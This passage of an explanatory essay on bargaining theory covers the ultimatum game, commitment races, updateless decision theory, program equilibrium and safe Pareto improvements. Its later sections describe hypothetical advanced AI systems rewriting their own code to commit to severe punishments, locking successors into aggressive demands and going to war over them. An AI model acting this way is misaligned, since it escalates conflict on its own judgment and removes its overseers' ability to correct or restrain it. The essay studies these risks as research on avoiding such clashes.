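The protection covers only threats to do the same damage whatever the other side does. If the neighbour could poison the owner's well, he would lose as much with a garden as with a workshop, and her ROSE value would stay at $3. But a conditional threat can still raise it. If she can wreck a workshop at no cost to herself but cannot harm a garden, and she goes first and commits to wrecking any workshop, his best option is the garden, worth $7. Her E then rises from $3 to $6, and her ROSE value to $4.50. Any damage above $3 earns her the same,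 because he can still get $7 from the garden. Under the CoCo value, and without the pigsty, her share would keep rising until the damage reached $9.

Another objection concerns a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so under the ROSE value she pays him one cent, however much she wants the bread. The reader who raised this case also suggested an answer, in which the baker phones the customer before baking and tells her that the ingredients will cost a dollar. If she is sure to want the loaf, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want it, she can commit to paying $2.02 if she does.

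This covers the baker's costs, but leaves him with an average profit of one cent. It also requires the customer to keep her word after the loaf is baked, which puts her in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker. Elhauge considers a similar problem with ships that make a living by searching for stranded vessels. If the salvage price does not cover the cost of the search, nobody will be there to make the rescue.

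The Responder may be in the baker's position. Suppose we say that in the ultimatum game the Proposer receives 10 dollars if the Responder says yes, and that he can pay her to say it. She gains nothing by saying no, so the ROSE value gives her a cent at most. Now suppose we say instead that nobody receives anything until both have signed the same division of the money. Whoever went first could then extract the whole 10 dollars, so the ROSE value is 5 dollars each. The two descriptions allow the same splits and leave both sides with nothing if they disagree. They differ in whether the money goes to the Proposer unless he agrees to share it, which is much of what the two sides are arguing about.

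## What happens when both sides can commit?

A Responder who is certain to reject anything below 9 dollars can expect 9 dollars from a Proposer who adapts to her. But the Proposer may also have committed to offering only 1 dollar. If neither gives way, both get nothing. Economists have studied such conflicts since the 1950s, usually in games where both sides make demands at the same time.

### Two demands at once

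In the *Nash demand game*, from Nash's 1953 paper on threats, each side names the amount it wants without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 dollars or less, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Every split is an equilibrium, as in the ultimatum game, because a side that faces a demand for 9 can do no better than ask for 1. Both sides demanding 10 and getting nothing is also an equilibrium. Selten's stricter test excludes none of these, since nobody makes a decision after seeing the other's demand.

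Nash narrowed the possibilities by adding a little uncertainty. Suppose neither side knows exactly how much money there is, so that a higher total demand is less likely to succeed. A side that asks for one more cent gains a cent if the demands succeed, but raises the risk of losing its whole demand. The extra risk is the same for both, so the side with the larger demand has more to lose from it. If there is still a chance of a deal and neither side wants to change its demand, the two demands must be equal, at about 5 each.

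Schelling thought the result would depend on which side managed to commit itself. Vincent Crawford turned this idea into a formal model in 1982. Both sides make demands, and if these are incompatible, each side learns how much it would lose by backing down and then decides whether to do so. Neither side knows this when it makes its demand, so a high demand is a gamble that the other side will lose less by backing down than by holding firm.

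A simplified version shows why both sides might take this gamble. Suppose each side can try to commit to getting 9 dollars, and each attempt holds with probability h, independently of the other. If only one commitment holds, that side gets 9 dollars and the other gets 1. If both hold, they get nothing. If neither holds, they split the money equally.

When the other side doesn't try, trying is worth 9h + 5(1 − h) = 5 + 4h dollars, which is always more than 5. When the other side does try, not trying is worth h + 5(1 − h) = 5 − 4h. Trying is then worth

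9h(1 − h) + h(1 − h) + 5(1 − h)² = 5(1 − h²).

This is more than 5 − 4h whenever h is below 0.8. In that range, each side does better by trying, whatever the other does. The table gives a side's expected payoffs when h is 0.5.

| | Other side tries | Other side doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| This side tries | $3.75 | $7.00 |
| This side doesn't try | $3.00 | $5.00 |

Both sides therefore try to commit, and each gets $3.75 on average, less than the $5 each would get if neither tried. A quarter of the time, both commitments hold and the whole $10 is lost.

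The limit of 0.8 depends on how much each side demands. For a demand of D dollars, the same calculation gives a limit of (D − 5)/5. If each side tries to commit to 6, h must be below 0.2 for trying to always be the better choice. If each tries to commit to the full 10, trying is the better choice for any h below 1, because a side that gives way to such a demand gets nothing anyway.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a similar result in 2008 with a model in which the sides choose their demands and pay a small cost to attempt a commitment. If attempts can fail, repeated elimination of inferior strategies leaves only one outcome, a clash with probability h². *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* draws the lesson that aggressive, incompatible commitments may be unavoidable when the sides can attempt them only before negotiations start.

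More reliable commitments can let the two sides avoid a clash. If h is above 0.8 in our example, a side that is sure the other will try to commit does better by not trying. When h is 1, there are two equilibria in which one side commits and the other gives way, and a third in which each side tries with probability 0.8. In the third, they clash 64 per cent of the time and each gets only $1.80 on average. Ellingsen and Miettinen also found three outcomes when attempts never fail. In two of them one side gets everything, and in the third a clash is very likely.

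*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can announce that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some threshold. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains, and an efficient one exists only if commitments are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A proposer who needs only a majority can leave out a member who demands too much, which makes such demands less attractive.

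These models treat h as fixed, whatever the two sides decide. In Crawford's model, each side learns how much it would lose by backing down and then chooses whether to back down, so h depends on both sides' choices. For many distributions of these losses, a complete breakdown is then no longer an equilibrium.

### When commitments wear off

Two sides whose commitments clash don't have to lose the whole 10 dollars if they can wait for each other to give in. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that last for a random length of time. The negotiators begin with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment has worn off. The agreement is more equal when commitments wear off faster.

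Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000) considered bargainers who might be *stubborn types*, people who never lower their demand. An ordinary bargainer can imitate one and hope that the other side gives in, much as an ordinary Responder in Kreps and Wilson's model rejects low offers to seem tough.

Suppose each side has demanded 6 dollars, so whoever gives in gets 4, and the money loses 1 per cent of its value each day. Waiting another day costs a side about 4 cents and gains it 2 dollars if the other gives in, so it is willing to wait if the chance of that is at least 2 per cent. If each side has demanded 9 dollars, waiting costs only 1 cent and could gain 8 dollars, so a chance of one in 800 is enough. Greedier demands therefore lead to much longer standoffs. If both sides are equally likely to be stubborn, an ordinary bargainer expects no more from the standoff than from giving in immediately,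 which is 4 dollars in the first case and 1 dollar in the second.

### Racing to commit first

An LDT agent doesn't need a lock or a bond to commit, because she will carry out her policy anyway. If both bargainers are LDT agents, h is 1 for each, and each would like to commit and have the other give way.

Kokotajlo (2019) called this situation a *commitment race* in *The Commitment Races problem*. He calls agents both bullies and cowards if they choose acts only for their expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation would suffer too much. When two such agents bargain, each therefore gains by committing first.

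"Before" refers here to the order in which the agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order of events in time. Suppose that on Monday the Proposer works out what the Responder will decide on Friday and fixes his offer accordingly. On Friday, without having thought about him at all, she decides to reject anything below 9. Although he acted four days earlier, her commitment comes first in this sense because he took it into account and she didn't consider his, so she gets 9.

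When both sides can commit, each has a reason to avoid learning about the other. If the Responder thinks carefully about the Proposer, she may discover that he is going to offer 1 whatever she does, and she might then give in. Committing before she finds out may seem safer. Both sides would be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the other. They may end up making important commitments when they know very little.

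Parfit noticed part of this problem in *Reasons and Persons*. In a story set on a desert island, he frees himself from slavery by becoming someone who ignores threats. He remarks that this works only because his enslaver foolishly failed to announce first that he would ignore any such change in Parfit.

Refusing to look at the other side's commitments doesn't end the race to commit first, because refusing to look is itself a commitment. In the game of Chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold can't be intimidated by an opponent who throws away her steering wheel, and if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains by doing so. But a driver who puts on a blindfold has committed himself to acting on what he already believes, and he hopes that his opponent will see the blindfold and swerve.

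Kokotajlo was mainly worried about advanced AI systems, which might make binding commitments by changing their own code. In his example, two systems think about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullying severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to war, although each made its commitment only to defend itself.

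The two rules can give similar shares, only 49 cents apart for the Responder with square-root utility. If each side refused anything worse than its own rule allowed, they would lose the whole $10 over that difference. With probabilistic rejection, they would lose only about 7 per cent of their deals. The damage in Kokotajlo's example comes from the severity of the punishment as much as from the disagreement about fairness.

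He thought the stakes were high enough to justify more work on avoiding such wars, though he did not claim that they were the likely outcome. He compared the danger to a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat.

### Refusing to reward the winner

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. If a Responder committed to rejecting anything below 6, he would treat her like the machine that demands 9, and give in just rarely enough that she gained nothing by her demand. Committing earlier wouldn't help her, because his response doesn't depend on when she committed.

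Mikhail Samin applies the same rule to the two drivers. Each driver loses 100 in a crash, gets 5 for going straight while the other swerves, and gets 2 from a fair arrangement, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If the other driver has committed to going straight, Samin would swerve 97 per cent of the time. She then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the 2 she would have got from the fair arrangement. Samin would crash only 3 per cent of the time, whereas a driver who never gave in would crash every time.

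The rule seems to fail against an opponent who cannot be influenced, such as a rock with "$9" painted on it. It makes sense to dodge a boulder that rolls onto the road by itself. But if people always give way to opponents they cannot influence, someone who wants a concession has a reason to become such an opponent, or to send one in his place. Companies do something similar when they have complaints handled by staff who cannot offer refunds.

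Samin answers that whether an LDT agent swerves for a boulder depends on why the boulder is there. The agent doesn't swerve if someone created the boulder because they expected people to swerve. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay, explains that the refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to become a rock, so it doesn't matter that the rock can no longer respond. Hiding where rocks come from doesn't help much either, because if most rocks that turn up in bargaining used to be greedy bargainers, people will be suspicious of every rock.

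This answer works only if the earlier bargainer took the refusal into account when she committed. If she committed without considering how anyone would react, refusing her cannot have influenced her choice, so the Proposer loses a dollar and gains nothing by refusing.

### Why the other side can make the same argument

DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that Yudkowsky's rule assumes opponents will adapt to it. The Responder insists on 5 because she expects the Proposer to see that lower offers won't benefit him. But she has chosen a policy that doesn't adapt to his, and he may have done the same, hoping she would adapt to him.

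Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless decision theory, makes this objection more specific. The other side could find out what you consider fair and punish you according to how far your view differs from theirs. If you adapted to them, you would change your idea of fairness.

For example, suppose the Proposer offers 3 dollars to any Responder whose fair share is 3 or less, and 1 dollar to anyone who thinks she is due more. A Responder who regards 5 as fair and uses probabilistic rejection accepts the dollar about five times in nine, so she expects 56 cents, when she could have had 3 dollars by lowering her fair share to 3. The Proposer risks very little, because he still expects almost 5 dollars if she keeps her fair share at 5, and he gets 7 if she lowers it to 3.

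She could answer by rejecting every offer from a Proposer who uses this rule. That would cost her 56 cents and him about 5 dollars, so he would have a strong reason to drop the rule if he were paying attention to her response. But he could also commit to ignoring it. Each new threat works only if the other side hasn't already committed to ignoring it.

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that he doesn't expect very capable agents to play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and the highest level wins 9 dollars. He expects them to choose policies that give nobody a reason to try to be more sophisticated than they are. If an opponent insisted on playing that game, he would refuse any offer below 9 dollars, whatever the opponent's level of sophistication.

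Soto points out that refusing would also cost Yudkowsky the dollar he was offered. He thinks that not rewarding sophistication is itself a standard of fairness, though a more abstract one than an equal split. Yudkowsky explains in his reply how agents who share this standard could avoid a race, but Soto sees no reason to expect that nearly all capable agents will share it.

Yudkowsky's confidence comes partly from the Prisoner's Dilemma. He developed a forerunner of FDT because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect. He suggests being equally suspicious of the claim that they would have to race. DiGiovanni thinks the two problems are different. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides can agree that they should aim for mutual cooperation, and they only need a way to trust each other. In the ultimatum game, both prefer any deal to none but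 disagree about which deal it should be.

An LDT agent could ignore this objection if her choice also settled the other side's. Two exact copies in identical positions would choose the same policy, so neither could gain by demanding more than half. DiGiovanni doubts that real bargainers will be so closely linked. Even if both accept the same decision theory, they may describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Which policies worked for them in the past will also have depended on whom they met.

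### Do fair demands have an advantage?

DiGiovanni doesn't expect most agents to make extreme demands, because more kinds of opponent will accept a fair one. We can check this with a population of three kinds of bargainer. *Yielders* give in to any demand and split equally with each other. *Fair* bargainers always insist on 5, and *greedy* ones always insist on 9. Both get what they demand from a yielder, and two fair bargainers get 5 each. When a greedy bargainer meets a fair one or another greedy one, both get nothing.

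If a share y of the population are yielders and a share f are fair, a greedy bargainer expects 9y and a fair one expects 5(y + f). The greedy bargainer does better only if y is more than 1.25 times f, so it is better to be fair when there are at least as many fair bargainers as yielders.

But a yielder does at least as well as a fair bargainer in this population. Both get $5 from yielders and fair bargainers, but the yielder also gets $1 from greedy bargainers, while the fair bargainer gets nothing from them. Insisting on $5 is worthwhile only if it makes other people less greedy. If too few people notice or care, every fair bargainer would gain by becoming a yielder, and greed would become more profitable as they switched.

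Kokotajlo has suggested that agents could protect themselves with a rule against being exploited, which they would follow even when giving in had better consequences. In an exchange with DiGiovanni, he agreed that such a rule doesn't guarantee a good result. Others can still harm an agent they can't exploit. A greedy bargainer who has already committed to a threat may carry it out against someone who will never give in, although he gains nothing by it. DiGiovanni notes that the commitment may have been a reasonable bet when the bargainer made it.

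Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni both think that some features of the world favour fairness. Kokotajlo observes that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. People also inherit habits and ideas of fairness that have already survived many conflicts. Kokotajlo expects these advantages to prevent most disasters, but neither he nor DiGiovanni thinks they justify dismissing the problem.

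### Updateless agents with different beliefs

An updateless agent may seem to have no need to make commitments in advance, because when she receives an offer, she can work out which commitment would have been best from her earlier viewpoint and act on it. DiGiovanni accepts that deciding this way could prevent some foolish mistakes. For instance, an agent who had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution could still take it into account when she met someone who used it.

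Updatelessness doesn't remove the conflict, because an updateless agent chooses her policy using her *prior*, the beliefs she held before she observed anything. If two such agents refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are like two drivers in a game of Chicken who have to choose at the same time.

Suppose two agents are splitting $10, and each can either hold out for $9 or give way if the other holds out. If only one holds out, she gets $9 and the other gets $1. If neither does, each gets $5, and if both do, they get nothing. An agent who thinks the other will hold out with probability t expects 9(1 − t) dollars from holding out and t + 5(1 − t) from giving way, so holding out is better if t is below 0.8. If both have a prior of 0.7, each expects $2.70 from holding out and $2.20 from giving way. Both therefore hold out and get nothing, although each chose the best policy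 by her own prior. If one of them had started with a prior of 0.9, she would have given way, and they would have split the money 9 to 1.

Soto argued in 2024 that no rule can tell every agent which information to respond to. An agent who makes her demand depend on what the other side does is less likely to clash with them, but easier to exploit, than one who doesn't. Which policy is better for her depends on what she expects others to do, so agents with different priors will make different choices.

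Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that updateless agents would be afraid of learning things. He thinks an updateless agent can learn anything safely, because she responds to each new fact as her earlier self would have wanted. Information harms her only if somebody punishes her for having it, and a rational opponent should not be able to gain by doing so.

Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said he had exaggerated their fear of information to make his essay easier to follow. His objection is that an agent's earlier self, knowing little about whom she will meet, has to decide which facts her demand will depend on. If she decides badly, the facts she learns later won't correct her policy.

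He also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. A more intelligent agent will be better at a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not at beating a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, since smarter agents can find better ways both to cooperate and to get a little more than the other side.

One proposed compromise is to update on computations but not on observations. An agent would take account of everything she could work out by thinking, such as the trillionth digit of pi, but would choose her policy as if she hadn't seen how a coin landed or what the Proposer had offered. Commitment races are so dangerous because they give agents a reason to avoid thinking, and this agent would never have such a reason.

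But the compromise would weaken the Responder's bargaining position. If she works out by reasoning alone that the Proposer's program offers 1 dollar to everyone, she takes this as given when she chooses her policy and accepts the dollar. A Proposer who foresaw this could gain by becoming such a program before she thought about him. The person who suggested the compromise accepts that it gives up some possible gains. Soto adds that other agents may not give up such gains, and that philosophers such as Quine have questioned whether we can sharply separate what we learn by reasoning from what we learn by observation.

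### A proposed solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that agents don't need to rush to commit. An agent can think for as long as she likes about what to demand, provided she commits before she looks at the other side's commitment. If both do this, neither can intimidate the other, and each has a reason to choose a demand that will probably be compatible with the other's.

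The essay also describes how to limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly. Suppose each side demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, then reduces the other's share by another half a per cent of the pie for every per cent by which its own share falls short of 51. If both end up with s per cent, then s = 49 − ½(51 − s), which gives s = 47. Together they lose 6 per cent of the pie instead of all of it.

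The second penalty is necessary because without it a side could safely demand 70 per cent. It would get 70 if the other asked for only 30, and would still keep 49 if the other asked for 51. With the second penalty, a side that takes more from its opponent also loses more itself.

Within a few days the author had become less confident. On 13 April he gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working, since an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while deciding what to demand. On 16 April he described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to her commitment: she would give in to an opponent who had irrevocably committed himself before realising that she would make this exception. She seems to lose nothing by adding it, because it excludes anyone it might have encouraged to commit, and it saves her from pointless clashes with the opponents it covers.

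But if many agents add this exception, those who commit without thinking about how others will respond will benefit. The race would then return, with ignorance as an advantage. The author still thought the penalties could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

He also considered the commenter's view that refusing rocks affects how often people become rocks. At first, this seemed impossible when the rock had been a much simpler mind than the person refusing it, because the simpler mind couldn't have predicted the refusal. He later thought that a complex agent might decide by simple reasoning that a simpler mind could also follow. If so, the exception would encourage some of the people it was meant to exclude.

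### Has anyone derived the split?

No one appears to have derived from LDT alone how two LDT agents would divide the 10 dollars. When a reader asked Samin whether any version of the theory could be used to calculate the results he described, another reader recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem. Some later work, including a research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, is about how to make clashes less harmful without first settling who should get what.

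Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, has thought about the problem on and off since 2009. He says he and others got stuck at roughly the same place. Yudkowsky has said what he would do in one particular game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn that into a general theory, even one as informal as his original description of UDT. Yudkowsky agrees that there is a basic difficulty he can't resolve. He says he was describing properties a solution should have, which rule out some naive proposals, and wasn't claiming to have derived a solution.

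Dai thinks there may be no neat solution. Agents might try to win the race by being as clever as they can, or combine racing with trading and cooperation. UDT does recommend a policy once we specify how likely each kind of opponent is and how each would respond, as in the example where the agents held out because t was 0.7. But t was an assumption about what the other agent would do, and if that agent also follows UDT, its choice depends on its own assumption about the first agent.

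## Can agents that read each other's programs agree on a split?

The previous examples often assumed that the Proposer knows how the Responder decides. One way to make this true is to have computer programs play the game and read each other's code. They can do this because a program is a file as well as a list of instructions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studied such games. Each player submits a program without knowing what the other will submit. A computer then runs both programs, and the players do whatever their programs output. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

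In the ultimatum game, the Responder might submit this program:

*Accept any offer of 5 or more. Reject any other offer.*

The Proposer might submit this one:

*Run the Responder's program on each offer from 1 to 5. Offer the smallest amount that it accepts. If it rejects them all, offer 1.*

His program tries 1, 2, 3 and 4 and finds that hers rejects them. It then tries 5, finds that hers accepts, and offers 5. Each player gets 5 dollars.

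Neither could do better with another program. Given her program, he would get nothing if he offered less than 5 dollars, and at most 4 if he offered more. Given his, she would get 1 dollar with a program that accepted everything. She would get nothing with one that rejected anything below 9, because his program would offer 1 and hers would reject it. The equilibrium depends on the last instruction in his program. If his program instead offered the least that hers would accept, she would do better with a program that rejected anything below 9.

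### Does the Responder have to be updateless?

The Responder can make this threat even if she follows CDT, because her choice of program causes the offer, as it did when she rewrote herself before the Proposer read her code. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma. A CDT agent who can only cooperate or defect will defect. But she can cooperate if she can submit a program that cooperates with copies of itself and defects against everything else, because one program reading another is an ordinary causal process.

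Her code has to be as binding as a deposit, or she will stop the program when it receives an offer of 1 dollar and accept the offer herself. The program also must not follow CDT when it answers offers, because it would then accept 1 dollar.

An LDT Responder may reject 1 dollar even when no code binds her to do so. Program equilibrium shows only that an agent who can visibly bind herself in advance doesn't need to reason this way. It gives no reason to think that rejecting the dollar without binding code is rational.

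### Almost any split can be an equilibrium

If we replace 5 with 3 or 9 in both programs, we get an equilibrium in which the Responder receives that many dollars. Tennenholtz proved more generally that any combination of strategies can be the outcome of a program equilibrium if it gives every player at least his *minimax payoff*, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold him to when he responds as well as he can.

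To prove this, he writes a single program that contains each player's part in the desired outcome. If everyone submits it, everyone plays their part. If a player submits anything else, the other programs detect the difference and hold that player to the minimax payoff. In the ultimatum game, the Responder can hold the Proposer to zero by rejecting everything, and the Proposer can hold the Responder to 1 dollar, the smallest offer the rules allow. Every split in the running example gives each player at least their minimax payoff, from 9 dollars for the Proposer and 1 for the Responder to nothing for the Proposer and 10 for the Responder.

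Economists call such results *folk theorems*. The best-known ones are about games repeated forever, in which players can punish a deviation in later rounds, but Tennenholtz's programs can punish it within a single game.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the idea to any device that can respond to the other side's device, such as a lawyer or a newspaper advertisement. It also lets players decline to commit and play the game as it stands. In the model, a device must respond to the other device, not to what the other side ends up doing. Suppose two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by 50 dollars. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each would have to be 50 dollars below the other. The shops can avoid this problem if each advertises what it will charge in response to every possible advertisement from the other.

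Their devices can also hold a lottery that neither side can rig. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, describes two firms that could each enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two that enter together earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If each firm's program tosses its own coin, the best equal result is an average of about 2.78 each. With a joint lottery to pick which firm enters, they average 5 each. To run the lottery, each device supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If either number was truly random, so is the result, whatever the other side supplied. Bargainers undecided between an offer of 5 and an offer of 6 could use the same method to settle on an average of 5.50.

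Readable code can enforce nearly any agreement, but the players have to choose one first. Each device in this construction contains a description of the agreement it will help carry out. If the descriptions match, both devices comply, and if they differ, each punishes the other. A Proposer whose device describes an offer of 5 and a Responder whose device describes an offer of 6 would therefore end up with no deal. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that achieving anything better than mutual punishment requires "substantial coordination".

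### Programs that look for proofs

Another weakness of Tennenholtz's programs is that they cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that two people could write such a program in different ways, and the two versions would defect against each other. If each program instead runs the other to see what it does, each may wait forever for the other to finish. The ultimatum game avoids this if the Responder's program looks only at the offer, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma both sides move at once.

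LaVictoire and colleagues instead use a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection might also seem possible. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" is true if it is provable. *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, implies that when a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement itself. So a proof that both cooperate exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. This works even if the two programs look completely different, and no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

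FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would earn more by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. LaVictoire and colleagues see nothing wrong with exploiting a program that cooperates blindly. They point out that people with a cold don't feel obliged to spread the virus in return for its not making them sicker. The Proposer's program above would similarly offer only 1 dollar to a Responder whose program accepted everything.

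Proof-based programs make it easier for players who want the same agreement to reach it. Suppose the Proposer's program agrees to an equal split if it can prove that the other program will too. It could then make a deal with any suitable Responder program designed to reach an equal split, even one written in a different language. But if the Responder's program agrees only to 6 dollars or more, no such proof exists, and both players get nothing.

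### A clash between two demands for six dollars

Even when programs can read each other, both sides may submit programs that insist on 6 of the 10 dollars. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) explains how this can happen. Each side may think the other will probably submit a flexible program, which asks for 6 but accepts 4 if the other program always insists on 6. The best reply to a flexible program is one that always insists on 6. If both sides reason this way, they both submit inflexible programs and get nothing, like the two updateless agents who each held out for 9.

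The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches the worst risks from advanced AI, worries about a similar case. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Being able to read code may even make such clashes more likely, because it makes aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive, according to the Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*.

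In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to make the clash less harmful without changing the demands. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves no side worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. For example, two countries that would go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as the war would have, without the fighting.

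In our clash, the two sides could agree in advance that if both insist on 6 dollars, each will get 4, the amount the other was willing to leave it. They would then lose 2 dollars between them instead of 10. If their demands are compatible, the agreement changes nothing.

They could save the last 2 dollars as well by splitting the money equally after a clash. But the Responder might propose a fallback of 6 for herself and 4 for the Proposer, and he might propose the reverse. Either split is also better for both than nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised that the bargaining problem can return as a dispute over which safe Pareto improvement to use.

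### What can each side count on?

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem with programs that renegotiate in three steps:

1. They work out what would happen if both sides stuck to their original demands.
2. If this would waste money, each side names a whole set of outcomes that it would accept instead. The set can depend on the other side's program.
3. If the two sets overlap, they choose an outcome in the overlap that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. If the sets don't overlap, the original result stands.

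In our example, the Responder could accept any outcome that gives her up to 6 dollars and the Proposer up to 4, as long as neither does worse than with no deal. On the same condition, the Proposer could accept any outcome that gives him up to 6 and her up to 4. Both could therefore accept the outcomes in which neither gets more than 4, and the best of these gives each of them 4 dollars. Armstrong's proposal, in which each side receives what the other thinks it is due, gives the same result. DiGiovanni and colleagues add an argument that each side has its own reason to take part.

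The starting point is the worst deal that a side could get without wasting any money. Suppose two sides are splitting 10 dollars and each can demand at most 9. If one side gets 9, the other gets 1, so each side's guaranteed minimum is 1 dollar. If the highest possible demand were 6 dollars, the minimum would be 4. The minimum depends on which demands are possible, not on the ones the parties actually make.

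Suppose the Proposer demands 9 of the 10 dollars and is deciding what split his program should accept if the two players' demands clash. If it would accept 3 each, a Responder who would otherwise have given way and taken 1 does better by clashing, which leaves him with 3 instead of 9. If it would accept only 1 each, she gains nothing by clashing. He can agree to this fallback without giving her a reason to clash, and he gets a dollar instead of nothing if they do. The same argument applies to her. For some beliefs the players might hold, neither has any reason to agree to more than this minimum, so two sides that each demand 9 could still lose 8 of the 10 dollars.

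The result requires that the players commit simultaneously, can read each other's commitments with certainty, and know each other's options and payoffs. Each player must also believe that the other's program won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. For instance, the Proposer must be confident that the Responder hasn't submitted a program that is less willing to accept his offers if he agrees to the fallback.

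### Do cheaper clashes lead to larger demands?

The argument for the fallback is a comparison between clashing and giving in to a demand that has already been made. But a side that must choose its demand in advance will also consider how bad a clash would be.

Suppose each side can either insist on 6 or be flexible. Two flexible sides split the money equally, and a flexible side takes 4 if the other insists. Let t be the probability that the other side insists, and c the amount each gets after a clash. Insisting is worth 6(1 − t) + ct, and being flexible is worth 5(1 − t) + 4t. Insisting is better if

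t < 1/(5 − c).

With no fallback, a clash leaves both sides with nothing, so a side insists only if it thinks the chance of a clash is below 20 per cent. If a clash leaves each with 3 dollars, the limit rises to 50 per cent. If it leaves each with 4 dollars, insisting is better unless the other side is certain to insist too.

For example, suppose each side thinks t is 0.3. Without a fallback, both are flexible and get 5 dollars each. With a fallback of 4 dollars, both insist and get 4 dollars each. The fallback makes a clash less bad for both sides, but here it also causes the clash, so each side gets a dollar less.

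This doesn't contradict the result of DiGiovanni and colleagues, who take each side's beliefs about the other's program as given. Whatever program the Responder has submitted, the Proposer does at least as well by agreeing to the fallback, even if she demanded more because she expected him to agree. The result guarantees each side a minimum payoff, which both still get in this example.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the result holds only if each side considers its own choice negligible evidence about the other's, or ignores such evidence, as a CDT agent would. An LDT agent who meets someone very like herself can't assume that evidence is negligible. If she agrees to a fallback, the other side probably does too, and both may then make larger demands.

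A party might refuse a fallback because accepting it could lead its opponent to demand more. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives the example of an AI called Clippy that expects its opponent, Friendly, to back down. If Clippy agrees to a procedure that rules out the worst conflicts, Friendly will have less to fear and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had opted out. But Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in that case, which may be harder than checking an ordinary commitment.

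Oesterheld and Conitzer's original approach offers some protection because the two sides bargain through representatives. Each side can tell its representative to bargain as though a clash would still leave both sides with nothing, so the representatives have no reason to raise their demands. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* describes the aim as a game that is strategically equivalent to the original but has better payoffs. However, the two sides know that a clash will do them less harm, and may decide to send tougher representatives.

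DiGiovanni, who wrote the 2026 research agenda, argues that safe Pareto improvements can reduce the cost of conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. He doesn't expect everyone to adopt them automatically. People or AI systems might first make commitments that rule out these improvements, or behave in ways that give others a reason to refuse them. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test AI models for such behaviour, and his follow-up, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how to begin.

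### Making commitments wait

Another proposal is meant to prevent the clash instead of making it less harmful. Both sides register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each commitment arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker can withdraw it until then.

Suppose the delay is one minute. The Responder registers a demand for 6 dollars one second after the start, and the Proposer registers a demand for 6 a second later. Both have time to notice that the demands are incompatible. Before the minute is up, each sends the system a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its demand. The side that registered later may make its decision depend on the earlier side's, but the earlier side normally can't do the same. The Proposer can therefore write "withdraw if she keeps hers". If she keeps hers, she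 gets 6 dollars and he gets 4, so no money is lost.

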